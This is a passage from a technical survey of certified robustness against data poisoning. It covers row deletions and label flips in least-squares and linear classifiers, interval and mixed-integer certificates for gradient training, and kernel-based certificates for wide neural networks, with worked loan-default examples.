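| Regression | Rows | Features | Smallest set found | Certified minimum | Time for the certificate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit, seven studies | 961–16,560 | 2 | 1–15 | Exact | Under 1 second | Freund and Hopkins |
| Incarceration | 504 | 48 | 28 | None | – | Freund and Hopkins |
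| Night lights | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 | 25 seconds | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Mexican cash transfers, ineligible households | 3,769–4,543 | 18 | 5–26 | 5–20 | 4–6 seconds | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Mexican cash transfers, eligible households | 9,489–10,781 | 18 | 224–555 | 119–178 | 24–50 seconds | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Oregon health insurance, seven outcomes | 21,384–23,407 | 18 | 72–257 | 21–77 | 7–9 minutes | Rubinstein and Hopkins |

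For the night-lights and Oregon data, the smallest known removal sets are 3.3 to 3.8 times as large as the certified lower bounds. We don't know whether smaller sets exist or the bounds are loose. Memory is the main practical limit, since the method stores several n × n tables and used up to 52 GB on the Oregon data.

The certificates for eligible households also apply to a modified regression. At first, the bounds failed after about 50 deletions. Rubinstein and Hopkins traced this to about 50 households, out of more than 10,000, that accounted for over 80% of the variation in land ownership. They replaced the land variable with its logarithm, which greatly improved the bounds. A lender could do the same with a feature like income, but would then have to use the modified model for its predictions too.

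Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that ACRE's upper and lower bounds nearly match when the data has no extreme values and k is not too large. If the rows are drawn independently from a distribution without extreme values and the labels follow a linear model with normal noise, the ratio of the bounds is 1 plus a term of order (d + k√d)/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds are valid for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

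### Why some regressions are fragile

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that if the rows are independent samples from one distribution, least squares can with high probability withstand the deletion of any k rows, as long as k is much smaller than n. They attribute the fragile economics results to extreme label values or to rows that are not independent. The theorem cannot replace a certificate for the lender, because an attacker's rows need not come from the same distribution as the others.

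The rows in a small influential set are not necessarily wrong, either. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) discusses a finding that rugged terrain hinders economic development in most of the world but not in Africa, and considers what we should conclude if this result depends on two small island nations. According to the paper, existing methods measure how much a result changes but offer little help in deciding when the change is a problem.

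### From a coefficient to a prediction

A certificate for one coefficient does not certify a prediction, because a prediction depends on all the coefficients. Among the five borrowers, deleting the one with 0 years raises the slope from 0.50 to 0.73 but lowers the intercept enough that the prediction for an applicant with 2 years falls from 1.70 to 0.96.

If the model has an intercept, we can turn the prediction for an applicant into a coefficient by subtracting the applicant's feature values from every row. The applicant's features are then all 0, so the prediction is the intercept. If the lender approves applicants whose prediction is above some threshold, we also subtract the threshold from every label. The sign of the intercept then gives the decision, so any method for auditing a coefficient's sign applies.

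For the applicant with 2 years, the borrowers' years become −2, −1, 0, 4 and 4. With a threshold of 0.5, their labels become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and the intercept is 1.2. No single deletion makes the intercept negative, but deleting both 6-year borrowers lowers it to −0.5. The approval is therefore robust at a budget of 1 but not at 2.

ACRE doesn't need this change of variables because it can bound the effect of deletions in any direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that choosing the new input x as the direction gives a bound on the prediction. Of the three quantities in the error bound, only B depends on x, so a lender could compute A and C once and reuse them for every applicant.

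OHARE is more restricted, since it requires a direction that doesn't involve the category columns. A prediction for an applicant from Montenegro includes Montenegro's coefficient, so OHARE as it stands cannot certify it. It could certify the difference between the predictions for two applicants from the same country, because the country's coefficient cancels. To certify an individual prediction, the lender would have to use ACRE, which can only certify a number of deletions smaller than the number of rows in the smallest category.

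## Flipped labels against any linear classifier

All the least-squares certificates assume that we know how the lender fits the model. An attacker may know only that the lender uses some linear classifier, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine. Gupta and colleagues study such an attacker, who can flip labels but not change features.

A linear classifier computes a score w · x + b from the features x, where b is the bias. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The attacker wants the applicant x_t to get the label y_t. The robustness r is the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives x_t the label y_t.

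Equivalently, r is the smallest number of training errors that a linear classifier can make while giving x_t the attacker's label y_t. To make such a classifier fit the whole table, the attacker must flip exactly the labels it gets wrong.

One of the paper's examples has a training set of 1,404 handwritten zeros and fours. After two zeros are relabeled as fours, some linear classifier fits every training label and classifies a particular test image of a 0 as a 4.

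### The triangle

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given threshold is NP-complete. They do this by turning vertex cover, another NP-complete problem, into a question about robustness. A graph consists of vertices, some of which are joined by edges, and a vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. The problem is to find a small one. The smallest vertex cover of a triangle has two vertices, since any single vertex misses the opposite edge.

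The triangle becomes a training set with one row per vertex and one row per edge.

| Row | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | +1 |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | +1 |
| Test point | (0, 0, 0, 1) | The attacker wants −1 |

The weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) with b = 0 fit all six training rows but give the test point a score of 3.

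Suppose for now that b is always 0. The fourth weight must be negative for the test point to get −1. An edge row's score is the sum of its two vertices' weights and the fourth weight, so it can be positive only if at least one of the two vertex weights is positive. But then that vertex's own row has a positive score, so the attacker has to flip its label. The flipped vertices therefore include an endpoint of every edge whose label stays the same. Flipping an edge's label never reduces the number of flips needed, because the attacker could cover that edge by flipping one of its two vertices instead.

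The minimum number of flips is therefore two, the size of the smallest vertex cover. If the attacker flips the labels of vertices 1 and 2, the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) fit every row and give the test point −1.

However, the definition in the paper allows any bias, and the printed proof fails when b is free. With weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = −2, the vertex rows score −1, the edge rows score 1 and the test point scores −1. The attacker needs no flips at all, and the same trick works for every graph. We can repair the proof by adding three rows whose features are all 0 and whose label is +1. A classifier with a negative bias gets all three wrong, which costs more than flipping two vertices. If the bias is not negative, the argument above still works. (A larger graph needs one extra row per vertex.)

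The theorem also follows from a 2003 proof that it is NP-hard to find the fewest errors any linear classifier makes on a dataset (cited in He and Little, 2023, *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*). If we compute r for each of the two labels the attacker might want, the smaller value is this number of errors.

### What the theorem rules out

Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, no fast method can compute r exactly on every dataset. Approximating r is also hard. According to *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010), even if some linear classifier is right about nearly all the examples, finding one that is right about slightly more than half is NP-hard. So a fast method that finds classifiers cannot guarantee an upper bound within a fixed factor of r on every dataset.

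The problem is manageable when there are few features. An algorithm by He and Little finds the fewest errors a linear classifier can make, and its running time is proportional to N^(D+1) for N rows and D features. It takes at most 1.2 seconds for 150 rows and three features. For the zeros and fours, which have 16 features, N^(D+1) is about 10^53.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a particular linear learner is hard to certify, because the difficulty comes from considering every linear classifier at once. For least squares under label changes, ranking the labels by weight is still enough to certify the learner.

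### The mixed-integer program

Gupta and colleagues write the search for r as a mixed-integer program. Its variables are the weights w, the bias b and, for each of the m training rows, a number δ_i that is 1 if the attacker flips the label and 0 if not. The solver minimizes δ_1 + ... + δ_m subject to

y_t (w · x_t + b) ≥ ε,
y_i (w · x_i + b) + M δ_i ≥ ε for every row i,
y_i (w · x_i + b) − M (1 − δ_i) ≤ −ε for every row i.

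A label times a score is positive when the classifier predicts that label, so the first constraint makes the classifier predict the attacker's label for the applicant. The constant ε, set to 10⁻¹⁰, keeps scores away from zero.

M is a large number, here 1,000, that lets δ_i switch constraints on and off. If δ_i is 0, the second constraint forces the classifier to get row i right, and the third only keeps the score below about 1,000. If δ_i is 1, the second constraint has almost no effect and the third forces the classifier to get the original label wrong. The limit of 1,000 excludes very few classifiers, because the solver can scale w and b down by the same positive factor until the scores fit, without changing any prediction.

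Solvers typically accept constraint violations of around one millionth, so with such a tiny ε they could accept a classifier whose weights and bias are all zero, with no flips. The answer would then be too low, so it would still be a valid lower bound but a less useful one.

### Bounds for larger datasets

The program is too slow for thousands of rows, so Gupta and colleagues built RobustRange, which computes lower and upper bounds on r instead.

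The lower bound comes from dividing the training rows at random into parts, solving the program for each part separately and adding up the answers. This sum is never more than r. The best classifier for the full table, which gives the applicant the label y_t, makes r errors, e_j of them in part j. The same classifier is available when the solver works on part j alone, so the answer for that part is at most e_j, and the e_j add up to r.

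The sum is often far below r because each part can use a different classifier. A linear classifier with d features can fit any labels on d + 1 points, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. A part with d rows or fewer usually adds nothing, since a classifier can fit all its labels and the applicant's too. One version of a movie review dataset has 6,920 rows and 768 features. Each part has only 346 rows if the dataset is divided into 20 parts, the smallest number that Gupta and colleagues mention.

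For the upper bound, RobustRange adds m + 1 copies of the applicant, each labeled y_t, to the training set and trains an ordinary classifier. If this classifier labels the applicant y_t, the number of original rows it misclassifies is an upper bound on r. RobustRange trains ten classifiers and keeps the lowest count.

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) had already used m + 1 copies in this way, but with a learner that always makes the fewest possible errors. Any classifier that gets the copies wrong makes at least m + 1 errors, and it is possible to get them right with at most m, so this learner always gives the applicant y_t and its error count is exactly r. Ordinary training doesn't minimize the number of errors, so RobustRange gives only an upper bound on r.

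### RobustRange on 15 datasets

Gupta and colleagues ran RobustRange on 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 training rows each. The table shows eight of them. For the last column, they flipped the labels that gave the upper bound, retrained a classifier and checked whether it gave the test point the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Upper bound as share of rows | Attack worked after retraining |
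|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 16 | 0.68 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Movie reviews (word features) | 6,920 | 300 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 784 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Loan default | 11,200 | 18 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |
| Essays (neural features) | 11,678 | 768 | 0.00 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
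| Tweets (word features) | 18,000 | 300 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 23.6% | 100% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 41 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |

On average, computing the upper bound took less than two minutes per test point, and computing the lower bound took less than four. According to the paper's introduction, average robustness can be as low as 3%, but the average upper bound for the digits is below 1%.

The lower bounds are weak, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets. On Census Income the median lower bound is 0, although it exceeds 500 for 5% of test points.

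The highest average, 560, is for the text dataset Emo with 768 neural features, and is hard to explain. With 20 or more parts, each part would have at most 584 rows, so most parts should add nothing. The results table also gives this version of Emo the same number of rows as Essays, while the word-feature version has 9,025, so that row may contain a mix-up.

### Comparison with influence functions

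Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, look for small sets of label flips that change a prediction made by a known model, regularized logistic regression. They rank the labels by influence score, as Broderick and colleagues did with deleted rows, and add up the estimated effects until the applicant's predicted probability crosses the decision threshold. This takes less than a third of a second per test point, but the estimates can be wrong. When they flipped the labels and retrained, the prediction changed for between 51% and 87% of the sets they found, depending on the dataset.

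They suggest that people could use these sets to contest a decision. In a hate-speech dataset where they had deliberately mislabeled 1,000 of 9,632 examples, they traced some wrong predictions to a single bad label.

In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, the influence method found a set for every test point on only two of the 15 datasets. When they counted each failure as flipping the entire training set, RobustRange needed fewer flips on average on eight datasets. But the influence method's sets can be much smaller when it succeeds. On the movie reviews with word features, it averaged 67 flips, compared with 1,758 for RobustRange.

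RobustRange's flips changed the prediction more often than the influence method's on 12 datasets according to the text, or 13 according to the table. This is partly because RobustRange often flips many more labels. On the same movie reviews, its attacks worked 99% of the time, compared with 61% for the influence method, but it used 26 times as many flips.

The two methods also measure different things. The influence method estimates how many flips would change the prediction of a learner that may misclassify many training rows, while RobustRange requires a classifier that fits every label.

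### When one flip beats a lower bound of 21

This difference matters most on data that no linear classifier fits perfectly. Suppose the lender has 81 past borrowers and uses only their years in the job.

| Years in the job | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 |

The lender chooses the cutoff with the fewest training errors and places it halfway between the neighboring values. A cutoff between 1 and 2 years gives 20 errors, and one between 2 and 5 years gives 21. The lender therefore sets the cutoff at 1.5 years and approves an applicant with 3 years.

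An attacker wants the lender to reject this applicant. Every linear classifier that does so makes at least 21 errors, so r is 21. The partition method splits the borrowers evenly into two parts, gets answers of 11 and 10, and adds them, so its lower bound is also 21. But if the attacker flips only the label of the 2-year borrower, the two error counts become 21 and 20, so the cutoff moves to 3.5 years and the lender rejects the applicant.

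The lower bound is correct for r as defined, but it overstates how many flips this lender can withstand. No linear classifier makes fewer than 20 errors on the original table, so 20 of the 21 flips are needed just to make a perfect fit possible.

We can correct for this if we know how many errors the victim tolerates. Suppose that after n flips, the victim trains a model that gives the applicant y_t and makes q errors on the altered dataset. This model makes at most q + n errors on the original labels. Any model with that prediction makes at least r errors on the original labels, so n must be at least r − q. In the example, r − q is 21 − 20 = 1, which is the number of flips the attacker needed.

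The lower bound is therefore a guarantee without adjustment only for a victim with q = 0, who uses no model unless it fits every training label. A hard-margin support vector machine is one such learner because it allows no training errors. For other victims, we must subtract from the bound the largest number of errors the model could make on the altered table. On Census Income, the average lower bound of 87 guarantees nothing for a model that gets 87 or more of the 80,136 labels wrong, an error rate of about 0.1%.

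If the victim always minimizes training errors, as in the example, q can grow during the attack. Each flip changes any classifier's error count by at most one, so if the best classifier that gives the current prediction makes s errors, the attacker needs at least (r − s)/2 flips. This bound is similar to the one from the vote gap for nearest neighbors.

Under Gupta and colleagues' definition, noisy data can also look more robust than clean data. When they corrected labels using each row's nearest neighbors, average robustness rose on two datasets and fell on the other 13. They suggest that their robustness measure may not match the neighborhood structure. A simpler explanation is that cleaning removes labels that no linear classifier could fit, which lowers r. Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect for logistic regression, where fewer flips were needed as they corrupted more of the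 labels, up to half.

The definition can also make an attack look easier than it is. If several linear classifiers fit the altered labels, the victim may choose one that keeps the old prediction. The attacks on the digits worked only 17% of the time after retraining, so two flips might not make the lender's own learner classify that 0 as a 4.

### A guarantee that the label is correct

Balcan and colleagues use the same number r to prove that a prediction is correct, not only that it stays the same. They assume that some linear classifier fits the clean table perfectly and is also right about the applicant. If the attacker has changed fewer than r rows, this classifier makes fewer than r errors on the observed table. Every classifier that gives the applicant y_t makes at least r errors, so y_t must be wrong. There are only two labels, so the other one is correct, regardless of how the lender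 trains the model. The guarantee also covers an attacker who replaces whole rows.

The assumption is demanding. For the 81 borrowers, it would mean that at least 20 of the recorded labels were wrong.

*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) points out that the guarantee is empty when two classifiers both fit every training label but disagree about the applicant, because r is then 0 for both labels. For linear classifiers, this usually happens when there are at least as many features as training rows. The paper proposes a modified guarantee that can be non-empty in such cases.

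## Linear models trained by gradient descent

Gupta and colleagues' bounds hold for every linear classifier at once, which is one reason they are often weak. A lender trains one particular model, usually by gradient descent. This procedure starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the error on the training rows. One step is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − (α / |B|) · Σ g_i(θ_{t−1}), summed over the rows i in B.

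Here θ_t is the list of weights after step t, α is the learning rate, and B is the batch of rows used in that step. The gradient g_i describes how row i's loss changes with each weight.

Each row's gradient depends on the current weights, so when a poisoned row changes the weights at the first step, it also changes the clean rows' gradients from then on.

Training with squared error is an exception when the attacker can change only labels. Each step is then linear in the model's weights and the labels, so a prediction after any number of steps is still a sum of the labels with fixed coefficients, plus a constant. The greedy test for least squares therefore works without change. For other losses, or when the attacker can change features or remove rows, there are no fixed coefficients to rank.

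### A flip whose effect comes and goes

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), where the label y is +1 or −1. The product y · score is the row's margin. A row with a margin below 1 pushes the weights towards its own label, and a row with a margin above 1 has no effect.

Suppose the training data covers four past borrowers, and the feature x is how many years each had been in their job, minus the average. Its values are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The first two borrowers defaulted (label −1) and the last two repaid (label +1). The model has one weight θ, gives an applicant the score θx, and predicts "repaid" if the score is positive. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses all four rows at each step, with a learning rate of 0.4.

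At the first step every margin is 0, so the four rows contribute 2, 1, 1 and 2 to the update. Their average is 1.5, and θ rises to 0.6. The two outer borrowers now have margins of 1.2 and stop contributing. The two inner ones still contribute 1 each, which raises θ to 0.8 at the second step and 1.0 at the third.

If an attacker flips the label of the borrower at 1, the pushes at the first step are 2, 1, −1 and 2, and θ rises only to 0.4, which is 0.2 lower than without the flip. But the outer borrowers then have margins of 0.8, so their pushes continue and θ reaches 0.8 at the second step, the same as without the flip. At the third step θ stays at 0.8, while the clean model's θ rises to 1.0.

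### An interval for each weight

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues run the training once with ranges in place of numbers, much as Antidote does for trees. Their method, AGT for short, keeps a lower and an upper bound for each weight and updates them at every step:

1. For each row, bound the gradient over all weights inside the current intervals.
2. Bound the average gradient, assuming that up to n rows in the batch are as harmful as possible.
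3. Subtract α times the largest possible average from the lower bound of the weight, and α times the smallest possible average from the upper bound.

The second calculation depends on the threat model. For deletions, AGT finds the largest average by dropping the n rows with the smallest upper bounds. For flipped labels or small changes to features, it calculates how much poisoning could raise each row's upper bound and adds the n largest increases. Replaced rows are harder to bound because a new row can have a gradient of any size. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip every component of every gradient to between −κ and κ, so n new rows add at most nκ to the sum. The certificate covers only a learner that clips its gradients in the same way.

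AGT picks the n worst rows separately for each weight in each batch, although a real attacker has to choose one set of n rows for the whole run. Like any loose bound on the gradients, this widens the intervals but keeps them sound, as *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, points out.

For the four borrowers and a budget of one flip, the total push at the first step is between 2 (after flipping an outer label) and 6. After this step, θ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and these bounds are exact.

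At the second step, an outer borrower's margin is between 0.4 and 1.2, so he may push by 2 or 0. An inner borrower still pushes by 1. Without a flip, the total is between 2 and 6, and one flip can lower the minimum by 2, to 0. AGT therefore bounds θ between 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Neither end is possible, because the outer borrowers drop out only when θ reaches 0.5. The lower end starts from θ = 0.2 but assumes they have already dropped out, and the upper end starts from θ = 0.6 but assumes they have not.

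The next table continues the calculation for a third step. It also shows what happens if we solve each step exactly but pass only an interval to the next.

| Step | θ without poisoning | True range, at most one flip | Each step solved exactly | AGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.8 |

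After three steps, AGT's interval includes 0, so AGT can't certify a prediction for any applicant. But all five possible training sets give a θ of at least 0.6, so every prediction is robust.

AGT's intervals can never get narrower, even when real training would bring different starting points closer together, because each step widens them by α times the width of the gradient's range. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data.

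Where these conditions hold, the method typically less than doubles the training time. On the MNIST digits with flipped labels, AGT computed its bounds in a few seconds. Levine and Feizi's partition ensemble needed about 20 hours to train 3,000 models, but its certificates were stronger in every test. On an artificial dataset of 3,000 points, Sosnin and colleagues used AGT to certify logistic regression against several kinds of attack. The bounds were tightest for deletions and loosest for replacements.

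### Better descriptions of the possible models

An optimization solver can remove the part of AGT's looseness that comes from interval arithmetic within a step. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) computes its bounds with mixed-integer programs that may contain products of two variables. According to Sosnin and colleagues, each program covers one training step, and the attacker may alter all training examples within fixed limits instead of choosing n of them.

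Solving one step at a time, shown in the fourth column of the table, corrects the lower end at step 2 but leaves the upper end too high. The upper end comes from a starting value just below 0.5, which lies inside the interval from step 1. No training set produces that value, since the only possible starting values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

Longer stretches of training avoid more of these impossible values. Sosnin and colleagues tested this on a two-class problem with 128 points, a model with ten weights, 14 training steps and a budget of one flip.

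| Method | Total width of the ten intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AGT with interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Solver, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Solver, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Solver, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Retraining with each of the 128 possible flips confirmed the last row, since each bound was reached by at least one flip. Solving the whole run at once was also faster than solving it five steps at a time, perhaps because each five-step piece needs its own set of programs and starts from wide intervals.

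Most of the precision comes from requiring some variables to be whole numbers. Replacing the products of variables with linear bounds barely widened the intervals, from 15.3 to 16.6, but letting the whole-number variables take fractional values widened them to 201.9.

Zorro, the method in *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024), describes the possible models with a zonotope instead of a box. In a zonotope, each weight is a number plus multiples of shared unknowns, which preserves information about which values vary together. Suppose θ = 0.4 + 0.2e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. If a training step subtracts half of θ, the result is 0.2 + 0.1e, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ as unrelated and gives the wider range −0.1 to 0.5.

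When both the data and the weights are uncertain, training involves products of unknowns. Zonotopes can't represent these products exactly, so Zorro replaces them with linear approximations. In experiments that compared its range of possible losses with the true range, the bounds were tight for small errors in the data and looser for large ones, regardless of the number of features. A zonotope lets every doubtful entry vary at once, so it is better suited to a lender who knows which entries are doubtful than to one who only knows that at most n rows are bad.

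### The whole training run as one program

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin and colleagues encode the attacker's choices, every training step and the final predictions in a single mixed-integer program, so the solver doesn't have to summarize the set of possible models between steps.

The program starts with the data. Each row i has a variable s_i that is 1 if the attacker changes the row and 0 if not. The row that training actually uses has features x̃_i and label ỹ_i, with labels now written as 0 and 1. For an attacker who may flip labels and move features by up to ε, the constraints are

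x_i − ε s_i ≤ x̃_i ≤ x_i + ε s_i,
y_i (1 − s_i) ≤ ỹ_i ≤ y_i (1 − s_i) + s_i,
s_1 + s_2 + ... ≤ n.

If s_i is 0, the first two lines force the row to keep its original values. If s_i is 1, the label can be 0 or 1 and the features can vary within their limits. For replaced rows, the limits cover the whole range of allowed feature values.

The next constraints describe training. At each step, a row in the batch has a score u = w · x̃ + b and a hinge loss of max(0, r), where r = 1 − (2ỹ − 1)u. The factor 2ỹ − 1 turns labels of 0 and 1 into −1 and +1. A variable h is 1 if r is positive and 0 if it is negative. When r is positive, the loss is r itself, and its derivative with respect to u is −(2ỹ − 1). When r is negative, the loss is constant and the derivative is 0. The constraint is therefore

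derivative = −(2ỹ − 1) h.

The preprint has −2ỹh instead, which would double the gradient from a "repaid" row and make the gradient from a "defaulted" row zero. The formula in *Abstract Gradient Training*, which uses labels of −1 and +1, is correct. Multiplying the derivative by x̃ gives the gradient for w, and one more constraint per step updates the weights.

Finally, each test input j has a variable p_j that is 1 if the trained model predicts class 1 and 0 otherwise. The number of test errors is

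Σ (1 − p_j) over inputs whose true label is 1, plus Σ p_j over inputs whose true label is 0.

The preprint swaps the two terms, which gives the number of correct predictions, so an attacker who maximized it would improve the model. Both errors are probably only in the write-up, since the surrounding text describes the intended quantities and the reported attacks cause misclassifications.

To certify the prediction for a single applicant, the solver would maximize 1 − p if the current prediction is 1, or p if it is 0. The prediction is robust exactly when the maximum is 0. When the solver maximizes errors on a whole test set, the same s_i apply to every input, so the result is the exact certified accuracy against a single poisoned table.

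### Attacks and certificates from an unfinished search

Suppose we ask the solver for the lowest θ that one flip can produce after three steps in the four-borrower example. At any moment the solver has two numbers:

- The best solution so far. Any assignment that satisfies all the constraints describes a real poisoned table and the model trained on it, so it is an attack. If the solver has tried flipping the label at 1, it knows that θ can be as low as 0.8.
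- The dual bound, a limit that no solution can beat. The solver gets it by relaxing the constraints, for example by letting the attacker flip half a label. Relaxing can only help the attacker, so if the relaxed problem never goes below 0.5, neither does the real one.

A dual bound of 0.5 already certifies robustness, because it shows that every possible model has a positive θ and therefore gives the same predictions. As the search continues, the solver finds the outer flip that gives 0.6 and raises the bound until it reaches that value.

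Improving one of these numbers doesn't necessarily improve the other. The constraints that turn h and p on and off contain large constants, and the relaxation is weak if these are much larger than necessary. Sosnin and colleagues take the constants from interval methods such as AGT, then tighten them by solving smaller optimization problems. When rows are replaced, they also give the inserted rows separate variables, so that the wide limits on an inserted row don't loosen the bounds for clean ones. To find better attacks, they swap a few poisoned rows for clean ones, retrain on a GPU and keep any change that does more damage.

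### Three small datasets

All the experiments use a single linear layer and give the solver one hour per problem. The first uses 80 flowers of two species from Iris, with 20 for testing, and an attacker who can replace eight training flowers. It tested the improvements to the solver. Tighter constants and separate variables made the dual bound converge faster but hardly helped find attacks, while the retraining search found strong attacks quickly. Together, all three improvements greatly reduced the time needed to prove an answer optimal.

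The second dataset, Diabetes, has 320 training patients and a numerical label for the progress of the disease. The attacker can change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each and tries to maximize the total training loss over the run. The optimal attack makes the loss oscillate instead of settling. A solver is necessary only because the attacker targets the training loss. Ranking the labels by weight would be enough to certify an individual prediction, since the model uses squared error and only labels change.

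The third is Halfmoons, an artificial dataset of 100 training points in two interlocking crescents. Sosnin and colleagues expand its two features to nine, so that a linear model can draw a curved boundary. The attacker flips labels to cause as many errors as possible on 40 test points. This is the dataset where the solver proved its answers optimal only for budgets below six flips.

Even these exact results are less impressive than they sound, because there are only about four million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels. Sosnin and colleagues note that at such budgets their retraining search can sometimes find the answer by trying every combination. Raising the budget to five flips adds about 75 million more combinations.

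On the same problems, the existing incomplete methods had a certified test accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the datasets. On Iris, for example, training uses batches of 20 flowers, and under AGT's analysis the attacker could control eight of them, or 40%, at every step. The integer program can't do worse than these methods, because its constants come from the same kind of bounds.

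### One seed and one order

Both AGT and the whole-run program assume that training always starts from the same weights and visits the rows in the same order, so each certificate applies to one random seed. If the lender retrains with another seed, he needs a new certificate, even if the data hasn't changed.

The assumption is easy to satisfy for flipped or replaced rows, since the new row takes the old one's place in its batch. Deletions are a problem, as they are for cross-validation groups, because ordinary software would move other rows between batches, while AGT leaves a gap where the deleted row was and averages over the rest of the batch. Assigning each row to a batch by its hash would again keep the other rows in their batches.

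The learning rate, batch size and number of steps must also stay fixed. If the lender stops training when the error on held-out rows begins to rise, and those rows may be poisoned, the attacker can influence the number of steps and the certificate no longer applies.

### Describing the final model instead of the path to it

A regularized support vector machine has a single best classifier, and full training reaches it from any starting point. Verification can therefore skip the training steps and use the conditions that the best classifier must satisfy. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* does this for label flips.

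The method uses the kernel form of the support vector machine, in which a number Q_ij measures the similarity of inputs i and j. For an ordinary linear model, Q_ij is the product x_i · x_j. The prediction for a new input t is the sign of

Σ y_i α_i Q_ti,

where α_i is the influence of training row i and lies between 0 and a constant C. Training chooses the α_i. A classifier is optimal exactly when every row meets one of these conditions:

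- Its margin is above 1 and α_i is 0.
- Its margin is below 1 and α_i is C.
- Its margin is exactly 1 and α_i is anywhere from 0 to C.

In the integer program, these conditions replace the whole training run. Each label needs one binary variable, plus two more to decide which condition applies, so m training labels require 3m binary variables however long training takes. Each product of variables has at least one binary factor, so a few linear constraints can represent it exactly. The prediction is robust if and only if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is positive.

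This certificate and the whole-run program cover different learners. A model trained for 16 steps on Iris is generally not optimal, so the optimality conditions don't apply to it.

In most of the experiments, the task was to classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, from only ten labeled nodes per class. With two classes, a budget of 5% allows one flip. On one citation graph, with a budget of 20% (four flips), no prediction of any graph model had an individual certificate. But a joint version of the program, in which the same set of flips applies to all the test nodes, showed that any single attack would leave more than 40% of the predictions unchanged.

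For poisoned features, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also replaces the training of a kernel machine with a mixed-integer program. The later paper on labels calls the resulting certificate incomplete.

### In what sense the result is exact for a neural network

Both papers on kernel machines are mainly about neural networks. As a network's layers become wider, its behavior during training approaches that of a kernel method whose kernel, the neural tangent kernel, is computed from the network's gradients. In the limit of infinite width, training with the hinge loss and regularization gives the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel. An exact certificate for the kernel machine is therefore also exact for the infinitely wide network.

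If the narrowest layer of a real network has width w, the network's output differs from that of the infinite-width kernel machine by an amount of order (ln w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. A positive worst-case score for the kernel machine therefore certifies the real network's prediction only if the score is larger than this difference, and then only with high probability. The certificate is also incomplete, because many robust predictions of a moderately wide network may fail this test. All the results in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* are for infinite width.

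Kernel certificates can also replace the black-box assumption in voting ensembles. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* computes how many label flips it takes to move each model's vote to each class. It then finds, in polynomial time, the combination of vote changes that alters the majority with the fewest flips. On CIFAR10, an ensemble of ten infinitely wide networks withstood up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the usual certificate could guarantee with 1,000 models.

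*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses voting without a kernel, which works for any network architecture. Graphs usually have too few labels to divide among the voting models. Splitting 40% of the labels in one citation graph among 281 models leaves each with about four labels for seven classes, so each model first has to generate extra labels from the ones it has. The certificate covers the ensemble and this labeling procedure, so a lender can't use it to certify an existing model.

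## What changes when the learning algorithm is verified instead of the trained model

Most research on verifying machine learning begins after training has finished. For a trained model M, an input x and a set N(x) of inputs close to x, a typical property is

for all x' in N(x): M(x') = M(x).

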